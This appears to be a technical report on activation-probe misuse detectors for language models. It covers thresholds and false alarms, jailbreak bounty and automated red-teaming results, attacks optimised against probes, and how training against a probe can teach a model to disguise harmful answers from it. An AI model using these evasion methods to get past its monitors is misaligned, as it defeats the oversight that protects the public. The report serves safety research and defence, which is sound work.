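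The share of refusals that are mistaken depends heavily on how common misuse is. If the two error rates stay the same and only 20 exchanges are harmful, the system catches 19 of them, and about 96% of its refusals are mistaken. With 1,000 harmful exchanges, it catches 950, and about 30% of its refusals are mistaken.

The escalations are even less accurate. At most 100 of the 55,000 are harmful, so at least 99.8% are false alarms. That would be intolerable if each escalation ended a conversation, but the external classifier clears more than 54,000 of them. The high share of false alarms is also a reason not to ban accounts automatically on a single flag.

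### Google's two-threshold cascade

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade that uses two thresholds on the probe's score. The system treats a request as harmless if its score is at or below the lower threshold, and as an attack if its score is at or above the upper one. A Gemini model reads and classifies only the requests that score in between.

With thresholds of 1 and 7, the request in the running example that scored −2 would pass and the one that scored 8 would count as an attack, without either going to Gemini. The administrator's request, which scored 3, and the malware request, which scored 2, would go to Gemini. In Anthropic's design, by contrast, a high probe score alone never causes a refusal, and the probe's score still counts after escalation.

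To choose thresholds, a team has to decide how bad each kind of error is. The researchers weighted the false positive rate on ordinary requests at 50, the false negative rate on attacks at 5, and the false positive rate on hard negatives at 2. They picked the thresholds with the lowest weighted average error on validation data.

One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. Because the weights apply to rates, each missed attack still counts far more than each false alarm when attacks are rare. If 100 requests in a million are attacks, one point of false alarms is about 10,000 harmless requests and ten points of misses is 10 attacks, so one missed attack counts as much as 1,000 false alarms.

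The published results don't match these weights, however. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the language models in the comparison, flagged 0.3% of short ordinary prompts and 0.7% of long ones. Its error rates on the other seven test sets add up to 91.3 percentage points. Its published overall error of 2.04% follows only if missed attacks have a weight of 2:

(50 × 0.3 + 50 × 0.7 + 2 × 91.3) / 114 = 2.04

With the stated weight of 5, Flash's error would be 3.14%. A weight of 2 also reproduces the other classifiers' totals to within rounding, so the published comparison weights missed attacks less heavily than the researchers say.

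The paper is also inconsistent about which classifier did best. Kramár and colleagues write that one version of their rolling-means probe, with MultiMax scoring, outperforms all the language models. But in their results table, that probe has an error of 2.50%, higher than Flash's 2.04% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 2.21%. The latest version of the paper still has both the claim and these numbers. With the stated weights, the probe would beat Pro, but its error would be about 3.6%, still higher than Flash's 3.1%. Elsewhere the researchers describe their best probes as comparable to Flash and Pro, which fits the table.

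A cascade that sent about 8% of cases from the probe to Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Sending more than the optimal share raised the error, which suggests that the probe was more reliable than Flash when the probe's score was extreme. A cascade could also have a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of Flash's cost.

These differences are small, and the confidence intervals are wide and overlap for most settings. The researchers also found the best settings by plotting results for many thresholds on test data, though they consider this harmless because they varied only one quantity. The evidence for a large cost saving is therefore stronger than the evidence for better accuracy.

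### What developers disclose about probes in use

Anthropic has described its cyber safeguards in the most detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the same two stages as the Sonnet 4.5 system. A probe screens all traffic and escalates whatever it flags as "cyber related" to an external classifier, and the two verdicts together determine whether the conversation is blocked. The probe selects traffic by subject, which includes a great deal of legitimate work, and leaves it mostly to the classifier to identify misuse.

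On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8 answers requests that the system blocks. Anthropic found that the classifiers fired so consistently during tests of cyber capabilities that Fable 5.1 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8 on those tasks. A mistaken flag is still worse for the user than no flag, but better than a refusal, which makes a lower threshold easier to accept.

Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards on Fable 5 triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That ceiling is a hundred times the 0.05% measured on Sonnet 4.5, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many exchanges and the Fable figure includes a deliberate safety margin.

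According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, and Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. Blocks could fall because of better classification or a higher threshold, so Anthropic's assessment of robustness matters as much as the percentages.

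Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offers security professionals three tiers of access with reduced blocking, after checking who they are and what they do. These checks provide the evidence of authorisation that a conversation often lacks. By default, the programme also requires that humans can review automated flags. Its page mentions only "safety classifiers" and doesn't specify whether they read text, activations or both, so it isn't separate evidence that Anthropic uses probes there.

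Probes also contribute to account review. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 based on the person's intent and skill, the help the model could give, and the likely harm. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Anthropic expanded its probes in response to detect such high-risk behaviour.

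Their most dangerous case shows why a developer would look at accounts as well as single exchanges. A group that ran a largely automated espionage campaign scored 100, but it used 30 attack techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. The group stood out because it chained those techniques together, with Claude carrying out many steps on its own. A classifier that judges one request at a time could easily miss that pattern.

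OpenAI has published less about how its probes work. It describes the activation classifiers it added for GPT-5.6 as part of a stack that also includes the model's own refusals and offline abuse detection. A separate OpenAI system runs activation classifiers at every token and escalates concerns to increasingly expensive automated investigators, aiming to issue an alert within 30 minutes. That system monitors OpenAI's own runs for unauthorised actions by the model, so it is a cascade built on probes but not a misuse classifier.

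An older OpenAI safeguard resembles these cascades. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of the safeguard's first tier as a fast classifier that determines whether content is related to biology. Nothing in that description indicates that the classifier is a probe that reads activations.

Kramár and colleagues publish error rates for Google's Gemini probes only from test sets, and these rates don't measure how often the deployed system acts on real traffic.

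### Why a good ranking doesn't guarantee a usable alarm

A classifier can have a high AUROC, the measure of ranking that Kale and Vishwanath used, and still be useless as an alarm. Suppose a test has 100 harmless cases and 10 harmful ones. Eight harmless cases score higher than every harmful case, and the other 92 score lower, so the AUROC is 0.92. If the team can tolerate false alarms on only 5% of harmless cases, it must set the threshold above every harmful case's score, and the classifier catches none of them.

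*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found that a probe with a high AUROC can still catch few or no failures when false alarms are kept low. The experiment ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as an agent on the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo. The agent attempted each case ten times, and the probes predicted which attempts would obey the injected instruction. One probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, reached an AUROC of 0.922. At a threshold set in advance to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which an attempt obeyed the injected instruction, and at 10% it caught four.

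Another probe, which read only the final token, raised more false alarms than intended. At the 10% setting, it caught 20 of the 38 harmful cases but raised false alarms in 18.7% of cases with safe attempts. When Gao combined that probe with a text-based monitor, the false-alarm rate was 20.0%. Chance would produce a gap as large as the probe's, between 10% and 18.7%, less than 0.2% of the time, so the cases used to set the threshold probably differed from those in the test. The detection rates are also less certain because the test had only 38 harmful cases, and Gao had required 40 in advance.

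Setting a threshold reliably takes a minimum amount of data. If a team puts the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases, the chance that more than 5% of future harmless cases will exceed it is at most 0.95 to the power m. Keeping that chance below 5% takes at least 59 cases. In another of Gao's tests, on agents using business software through a browser, only 23 were available, so the method set no threshold, despite an AUROC of 0.874. By the same formula, a team would need about 6,000 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most 0.05%. A large developer can easily collect that many, but a small research team may not be able to.

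A cautious threshold set on limited data also reduces detection. Gao had 69 harmless cases for setting thresholds on the high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues. A monitor that combined activations with text features had an AUROC of 0.957. Its threshold was meant to allow up to 5% false alarms but produced 0.7%, and the monitor caught 64% of high-stakes cases. Text features alone caught 38%, so adding activations still helped considerably.

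Training a probe for its intended threshold may work better than training it to rank well overall. Gao tried this on a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. The result is exploratory, and a similar attempt at the 5% setting made detection worse.

A team also has to decide what counts as one false alarm. If a monitor has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each step of a harmless task, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten steps (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 64% over twenty. Even at Anthropic's 0.05% rate, a harmless task of 1,000 exchanges would have a 39% chance of being interrupted. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a task that triggers one false alarm probably contains more of the same material.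 Some users would therefore be interrupted many times, while most would not be interrupted at all. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI has warned that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks that have nothing to do with cybersecurity.

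## Testing a fixed probe against attackers who adapt to it

A team sets a probe's thresholds using requests that people have already written. An attacker whose request fails can write another, so the team can't infer from error rates on recorded examples how long the probe will withstand someone who keeps trying.

As long as a probe's parameters, its threshold and the protected model stay the same, a request that gets past the probe once will keep getting past it, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it or share it. Failed attempts also help the attacker, because each one gives information about a decision boundary that doesn't change.

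Keeping the probe out of training doesn't prevent attackers from searching for inputs that it misses, because they change the input, not the model. But the attack only works if the model still understands the disguised request and answers it usefully. A test therefore has to measure how much effort it takes to find an input that scores low on the probe and still gets harmful help.

### What attackers can learn from different kinds of access

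Most attackers see only whether the system blocked a request, not how far its score was from the threshold. If the threshold is 0, rewordings that score 8 and 1 are both blocked, and attackers can't tell that the second is closer to getting through. They may not even know whether the classifier or the model's own refusal training stopped the answer. Even so, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed an automated search that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers using only whether the system blocked each input.

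An attacker who can see the probe's scores can tell whether each change to a request helped, even if the system still blocks it. A fall from 8 to 5, for example, is progress. A developer can hide scores from users but give them to its own testers, who should then find weaknesses sooner than outsiders do.

An attacker who has the weights of both the model and the probe can calculate how any change to the input would affect the score, and can do so on private hardware, where nobody counts attempts or bans accounts. For a closed model such as Claude or Gemini, the attacker would have to steal the weights or get help from an insider, and anyone who had the model's weights could run it without the probe. Full-access tests are still useful for estimating the worst case. They are more directly relevant when a company offers a publicly available model behind a private probe, because attackers can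 then study the same model offline. Customers who can fine-tune a hosted model have a different kind of access, since they can change the activations that a given input produces.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers found more sophisticated vulnerabilities when they had deeper access. The company gave them prototypes of safeguards before release and versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. A report that testers found no jailbreak is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what access they had.

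### Anthropic's bounty results

Anthropic runs a bounty programme that rewards anyone who finds jailbreak techniques of concern. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues asked red-teamers to find a single strategy that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models wrote a grading rubric for each question and scored the answers against it. An answer counted as harmful if its rubric score was at least half that of a model without safeguards. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

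These rules measure resistance to broad strategies. A strategy that got complete answers to five questions and nothing on the other three wouldn't count, though an attacker might need only one of those answers.

The table gives the results for the four systems whose costs and refusal rates appeared earlier, with a 95% interval for each rate.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
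|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Probe, then external classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The intervals treat each count as a draw from a Poisson distribution, which describes how many rare, independent events occur when the average number is λ. For the system with a probe, the upper limit is the λ at which testers would find one vulnerability or none only 2.5% of the time:

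e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ = 5.57

The lower limit is the λ at which they would find at least one only 2.5% of the time:

1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ = 0.025

Dividing these by 0.198 million queries gives 28.1 and 0.1 per million.

All four intervals overlap, but the true rates could still differ, so a direct comparison is useful. Of all the queries sent to the system with a probe and the previous generation, 22% went to the system with a probe. If both had the same true rate of vulnerabilities per query, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of their 14 vulnerabilities would be in the system with a probe.

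The comparison with the cascade of two external classifiers is more relevant to the probe, but it is even weaker. At that cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. The ranking is therefore only suggestive. The data are consistent with the probe making the system more robust, but also with it making the system about three times as easy to break. Testers would have needed to run about 634,000 queries and find only one vulnerability to bring the upper limit on the probe system's rate below the cascade's measured rate.

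These intervals understate the true uncertainty. Attempts aren't independent, because one person who finds a promising approach will try many versions of it. The protected model was Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first test, Claude Opus 4 in the next two and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the last. The researchers doubt that the change of model matters much, since earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. They also changed the questions and the bounty structure for the test of the two-classifier cascade.

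Discovery times are similarly hard to compare. The one vulnerability in the system with a probe took 30 hours to find, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming. The quickest discovery against each of the other systems took less time, but the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally hard to break.

No strategy in the bounty tests got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions from either cascade. Four strategies succeeded against the previous generation, and one against the exchange classifier. However, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two external classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so the bounty result did not mean that none existed for that cascade.

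A successful jailbreak can also make the model less useful. The researchers tested two attacks of the kind that had beaten the previous generation by measuring Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with the first attack and to 49% with the second. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing with the first attack and about half with the second. These results did little to reassure the researchers, because such a large difference between two attacks suggests that someone could find another that reduces accuracy less.

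### Automated red-teaming against the bounty

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as its hundreds of bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal on October 6, 2026. Anthropic compared an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. The system did better in 23 of 24 tests and finished within 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026).

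Anthropic built the system, called Anvil, on Claude. A Chinese news report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), says the 24 tests paired eight questions with three generations of production classifiers. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the human testers for 23 pairs and tied on the other. In one of the bounties, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three more.

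The rate of one vulnerability in 198,000 queries therefore depends on the attacker as well as the classifiers. Anvil may have had better access than an outsider would. 智东西 reports that Anvil's predecessor lacked a tool for checking classifier scores, which implies that Anvil has one. The results are for whole classifier systems, so they don't show how much of the weakness was in a probe.

Human testers were still useful because they found attack strategies that Anvil missed. When Anthropic grouped a sample of attacks into 54 strategies, both sides had found 30, only humans had found 18 (a third of the total), and only Anvil had found 6. The strategies that only humans found were usually less effective, though, with a median score of 0.38 against 0.65 for Anvil's own.

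Anvil's advantage was also large in cybersecurity. Two outside expert teams made more than 42,000 requests over more than 225 hours without finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Anthropic also had experts and Anvil attempt the same 24 combinations of task and protected model. The experts tried 22 and reported 11 successes, but in nine a less protected model had done some of the work, which broke the rules of the test. Those nine still matter for judging the risk, because a real attacker wouldn't follow the rules. Anvil succeeded on all 24, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to find the first break.

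An outsider can't easily use Claude to run the same kind of search. When Anthropic turned on the safeguards for the model that powers Anvil, the safeguards stopped 97% of Anvil's sessions, 85% of them at the first request. An outsider would need a capable model with weaker safeguards. Anvil tends to succeed more often with a stronger model, so this kind of search will probably improve as models do.

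### An outside comparison of developers

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) compares safeguards across companies. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models, using combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

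| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |

FAR.AI calls its standard a floor because it covers only known techniques, and attackers can invent others. Two models withstood all the known techniques, so a developer can make this kind of attack much harder. The results don't show how much probes contributed. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all put probes on some of their models, yet their models' results differed widely.

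### Attacks on the probe itself

Google's results allow a more direct comparison between a probe and a language model doing the same job. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 42.46% of the prompts from adaptive red-teaming, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65%. The researchers kept these prompts out of both training and validation.

The probe's overall error of 2.64% barely reflects this weakness. With the weights that reproduce the published totals, adaptive attacks have a weight of 2 out of 114, so missing 42.46% of them adds only 0.74 percentage points to the overall error. A developer who compared classifiers by overall error could easily pick one that is more vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Kramár and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem of adaptive attacks, and they cite work arguing that a solution may be impossible.

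*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what an attacker with full access could do. Its probe detected prompt injection using one layer of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The probe ranked attacks above deliberately similar harmless questions with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.709 for a classifier that read the text. It also caught every attack in tests of five fixed kinds of disguise.

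Wen and colleagues then optimised attacks against the probe's score. At a 5% false positive rate, the share of attacks that the probe caught fell from 1.00 to 0.48, and the model still followed the injected instructions. Tests with fixed disguises had not revealed this weakness. The text classifier's detection rate barely changed, falling from 0.625 to 0.600. They conclude that the probe is useful alongside other detectors but shouldn't be the only defence.

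There is less evidence about probes that monitor the answer as the model writes it. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) originally reported that such a probe caught 65% of attacks aimed at it. In November 2026, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code left the paper's empirical results unsupported, so the 65% figure can't count as evidence.

Mitra's theoretical argument doesn't depend on those experiments. It concerns defences that decide whether to act by checking how closely an activation at one layer matches a harmless reference. If an attacker can make a harmful request produce a matching activation, the defence won't act, however often it checks. This is almost true by definition. Only experiments can show whether an attacker can find such a request and still get a useful answer.

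### What a second detector adds

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the attacks that lowered the probe's score had little effect on the text classifier, which is the main argument for combining detectors that work differently. After the attack, the probe missed 52% of cases and the text classifier missed 40%. If those misses were independent, both detectors would miss 21% of cases (0.52 × 0.40), and a system that acted when either one fired would catch 79%. If the probe also missed every case the text classifier missed, the pair would catch only 60%. Either way, the pair would catch more than the probe alone, but it could raise up to twice as many false alarms.

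How the detectors are connected matters as much as how different they are. In a cascade like Anthropic's or Google's, the text classifier would never receive the 52% of attacks that the probe missed, so the system would catch at most 48%. A developer could also send the text classifier a random sample of low-scoring traffic. This wouldn't stop many attacks, but it could reveal that the probe had started missing them.

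The experiment probably overstates how much protection a second detector gives, because the attacker was trying to beat only the probe. An attacker who knows about both can look for inputs that get past both. That should be harder, since fewer inputs will work, but the text classifier's small drop doesn't measure how much harder. Probing more layers of the model has a similar limitation, because although the attacker has to change more at once, all the layers respond to the same input.

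*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes another detector that Anthropic has added. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the detector flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026, it has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

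That is practical evidence that one kind of detector can find what others miss. But the assessment comes after the response, so it is better suited to finding accounts for review than to stopping the first harmful answer. It also comes from the same model the user has been trying to manipulate, so a jailbreak that affects the model's answers might affect its assessment too.

### Keeping the probe secret

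A developer can hide the probe's parameters, scores and threshold, which might make attacks less effective. In the two-entry example, suppose an attacker builds a substitute probe with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, and finds a rewording that moves the activation from (3, 1) to (1.8, −0.6). The substitute's score falls from 8 to −2. If the developer's secret probe has w = (4, 1) and b = −5, the same rewording lowers its score from 8 to 1.6, which is still above a threshold of 0.

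The benefit depends on how different the two probes are. If both learned from similar examples on the same model, they may end up with similar weights, and an input that gets past one will probably get past the other. The developer can't avoid this by choosing a probe's weights at random, because random weights are unlikely to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) proposes defending against adaptive attackers by aligning the model's representations of harmful behaviour with a random direction that only the developer knows. The detector measures how closely an activation matches that direction. An attacker can practise on a substitute model and detector but doesn't know the real direction. The method requires shaping the model to suit the detector, so a team can't use it if it wants to leave the model untouched.

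Secrecy at best slows an attacker's search. UK AISI succeeded while seeing only whether each input was blocked, which shows that hiding the scores isn't enough to protect a classifier.

### Limiting attempts and banning accounts

A hosted service can count how often each account triggers its safeguards. A single flag is weak evidence of misuse, but several are stronger evidence. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a harmless user who sends 1,000 requests will average 0.5 refusals. If the errors were independent, only about one such user in 5,800 would have five or more.

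If a provider bans accounts after five refusals, someone searching for a jailbreak will be banned much sooner than an ordinary user. An attacker who is refused half the time would reach five refusals in about ten attempts, so making 198,000 attempts would take nearly 20,000 accounts. These assumptions are invented, but they show why the number of attempts in a red-team test matters. An attack that takes thousands of requests may be practical for a tester with unlimited access and impractical for someone who keeps losing accounts.

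A biologist whose ordinary work resembles the harmful examples could be refused five times in a day, so automatic bans would fall mostly on certain professions. A human review or an identity check before the ban would reduce that harm. Attackers, meanwhile, can open more accounts, wait between attempts, or do part of their search on another system.

Anvil's tests give some indirect evidence that classifiers and account limits work well together. 智东西 reports that most cybersecurity tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages on an unprotected model and 1,000 to 10,000 on a protected one. The safeguards raised the cost of an attack by up to 28 times but didn't prevent the attacks. The extra messages give the developer more chances to notice and ban the account.

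Limits on requests would have to be strict to stop the most efficient searches. In tests of classifiers that protect a model's hidden reasoning, Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200. A limit low enough to stop the human experts might therefore have no effect on Anvil.

An attacker can also split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. In November 2026, Anthropic began a public beta that looks for misuse across multiple requests and sends suspicious cases to the customer's security team. Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer keeps the conversations and Anthropic receives only monitoring metadata. This lets companies with strict privacy rules use the monitoring, but leaves the investigation to the customer. If the customer's own staff are responsible for the misuse, they might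 be able to ignore the alert.

Kramár and colleagues also present their probes as a supplement to measures that act on users. Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter protections for more capable models, lists offline monitoring, access controls, threat intelligence and rapid response alongside the classifiers. None of the red-team results above measures how much account bans reduce successful misuse, so the argument for bans depends mainly on how many attempts an attack requires.

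### Refitting the probe after an attack

A team that finds a successful attack can add it to the probe's training examples and refit the probe, which is faster than retraining the model. ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' policies, quotes an August 2026 text in which Anthropic commits to regularly updating its classifiers with data from monitoring, incident response, its bounty program and red-teaming.

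After the team refits the probe, attackers can't be sure that a request that evaded the old version will still work. They can still search for one that does, and each new version is a fixed target until the next one replaces it. The team also has to recheck the threshold, because training the probe to catch a new disguise may make it flag harmless requests that resemble it.

The best evidence on repeated updates comes from classifiers that protect hidden reasoning rather than detect misuse. Anthropic tested successive versions against recorded attacks and against Anvil, which could adapt. The share of recorded attacks that the classifiers missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, a nearly 80-fold improvement. The improvement against Anvil was much smaller. The number of requests needed for half of its sessions to succeed rose from 2,631 to 9,003 on Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 on Fable 5.1.

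The rate of successful attempts in real traffic also fell, from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1. Anthropic made other improvements during the same period, so the updates may not explain the whole drop. Updating the classifiers seems worthwhile, but a team that tests each new version only on old attacks will greatly overestimate how much harder that version is to beat.

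## Closing the routes by which probe results reach the model's training

Refitting a probe on new attacks changes only the probe. But those attacks and the probe's classifications of them are also useful for training the protected model, and a team can start using them that way without anyone deciding to. Keeping the probe out of training therefore requires finding every route by which its results could get in.

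### The argument for separation

Training adjusts a model's weights according to an objective and a set of data, both of which people choose. If the probe's results don't influence the objective, the data or the people choosing them, training would have produced the same weights with a different probe or with none, so it can't have steered the weights towards values that lower this probe's scores.

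A team can test for these routes by asking whether the trained model would be any different if someone had secretly replaced all the probe's scores with random numbers before training began. If it would, the probe's results are reaching training somehow. The team can run part of this test by rebuilding its training set with random scores and checking that the files are identical to the originals. It can't replay human decisions, such as a researcher looking at a chart of probe scores before picking a setting, so it needs records of those.

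The argument also requires that nothing else in training pushes the weights in the same direction. For example, a team could pass the scrambling test while training the model against a different detector that responds to the same features.

### How a penalty moves the activations

The direct route is to add the probe's output to the training objective:

L(θ) + λ p(h_θ(x))

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L for the ordinary training loss, h_θ(x) for the activation that input x produces, and p for the probe's probability of misuse. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. For a linear probe with a sigmoid, the gradient is:

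∇L(θ) + λ p(1 − p) Jᵀw

J is a table of how much each entry of the activation changes when each of the model's weights changes. Training moves θ a small step of size η in the opposite direction to the gradient. To a first approximation, the penalty's part of that step changes the probe's raw score by:

−ηλ p(1 − p) |Jᵀw|²

The last factor is a squared length, so it can't be negative, and the penalty pushes the score down whenever the model's weights can affect it. Depending on J, the activation may also move in directions that don't affect the score, but the score still falls.

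In the two-entry example, suppose the malware request at (3, 1) moves a distance of 1.6 against w, which is (3, 4), with no sideways movement. It ends up at (2.04, −0.28), and its score falls from 8 to 0. Its position along the perpendicular direction, (4, −3), stays at 1.8 units.

If the later layers of the model use that perpendicular position to write the malware, the model can still write the same malware with a score of 0. If they use the position along w, the answer changes too, and the penalty may have removed some of the harmful behaviour. The penalty is equally low in both cases, so the outcome of training depends on the ordinary loss and on which change is easier to make.

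A penalty on the probability has little effect on requests with high probe scores, because the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.0003 at a score of 8, compared with 0.25 at a score of 0. A team could instead penalise −log(1 − p), the loss for a harmless label. The factor is then p, which is nearly 1 at a score of 8, so the penalty has the most effect on the harmful requests that the probe detects best.

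### Why a reward has a similar effect

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers, each gets a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. A common method changes the weights in this direction:

E[R(y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x)]

π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x, R(y) is the reward, and E is the average over answers the model might give. The method treats R(y) as a plain number and never differentiates it. If the team subtracts a tenth of the probe's score from the reward, no gradient passes through the probe, but the reward still depends on its verdict.

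Suppose the model can answer a malware request in plain words, for a probe score of 8, or disguise the same answer as a recipe, for a probe score of −2. The answers are equally useful to the requester, so only the probe makes their rewards differ, and the disguised answer earns 0.1 × 10 = 1 more. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and each update is a gradient step on the log-odds with a step size of 1, the probability of the disguised answer rises to 56% after one update and 87% after ten.

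This pressure acts mainly on the words of the answer. A refusal would probably score low as well, so the model might learn to refuse. It might also learn to write recipes, if the rest of the reward favours useful answers. The activations for any given text change only as a side effect.

Probes that read only the user's prompt, as Google's do, are a partial exception. They give every answer to the same prompt the same score, and adding the same amount to every answer's reward has no average effect on training, because the answers' probabilities must still add up to 1. The exception doesn't hold in long conversations and agent tasks, where the model's earlier output becomes part of the next prompt. It also doesn't apply to Anthropic's probe, which scores the answer itself.

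### Indirect routes

Most teams would notice a probe in the loss or the reward. The routes in the table are harder to notice because the probe may not appear anywhere in the training code.

| Route | What reaches training | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering transcripts by score | A decision to keep or delete each conversation | Rebuild the dataset with scrambled scores and compare the files |
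| Labelling refusal data with the probe | A label for each request, including the probe's mistakes | Have people relabel a random sample without seeing the scores |
| Choosing checkpoints (versions saved during training) | A choice among the saved versions | Write down the selection rule before training starts |
| Tuning settings, such as the learning rate or data mix | A small choice in each of many experiments | Count the experiments in which the person choosing saw probe scores |
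| Fixing failures the probe found | The kinds of failure that the probe can detect | Record how the team found the failure behind each new training example |
| Training on another detector | Whatever that detector has in common with the probe | Compare the two detectors' scores on harmful cases alone |

Filtering training data with the probe reduces the amount of harmful material but leaves the part that the probe can't detect. Suppose 1,000 training conversations contain harmful help and the probe catches 95% of them. Filtering leaves the 50 that the probe misses. If the team had instead deleted 950 at random, the probe would miss only two or three of the remaining 50. The filter may still be worth using, since 50 harmful examples probably do less damage than 1,000, but training on those 50 teaches the model to give harmful help in forms that the probe misses.

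Labelling refusal data with the probe can also lead the model and the probe to miss the same harmful requests, even if the model never learns to hide anything. Suppose the model's refusals and the probe each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. If the model learned what to refuse from the probe's labels, it may answer the same requests that the probe misses, and up to 10% could get past both.

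Training on another detector is the route that passes the scrambling test, because the team never uses the original probe's scores. Suppose the other detector is also a linear probe, with w = (4, 1) and b = −5. It gives the request at (3, 1) a score of 8. Training against it until that score reaches 0 moves the activation to about (1.12, 0.53). This also lowers the original probe's score from 8 to about 0.5, although nobody trained against that probe. If the other detector's weights had been (4, −3), at right angles to the original probe's weights, the original probe's score would have stayed at 8.

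This route matters because developers use one detector to build another. In one experiment, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues fitted probes to the scores of a text classifier. A company that did this and then used the text classifier to train refusals would be training the model against something close to its probe. Two good detectors will agree on most requests, since both separate harmful requests from harmless ones. It is more useful to compare their scores on the harmful requests alone, where a high correlation suggests that they have the same weaknesses.

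### When the probe changes the data by doing its job

A live probe affects what the company's logs contain, even if nobody looks at its scores. When it stops a harmful answer, the log contains only a fragment of it. The only complete harmful answers in the logs are those the safeguards let through, and some users will have rated them highly. A team that trains on highly rated conversations could therefore reward the model for harmful answers that the probe missed.

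Scrambling stored scores won't reveal how blocking affected the training data, because the blocking has already happened. The team can use people or an unrelated classifier to remove harmful conversations before training. It can also use logs from a shadow deployment like Anthropic's, in which the system blocks nothing.

Running a probe during reinforcement learning creates a similar problem. If an alert ends a training task early and the scoring code counts unfinished tasks as failures, the probe's output becomes part of the reward, even if the team never intended it. Discarding those tasks is better, but the probe still influences training, because successful misbehaviour is then rewarded only when the probe misses it.

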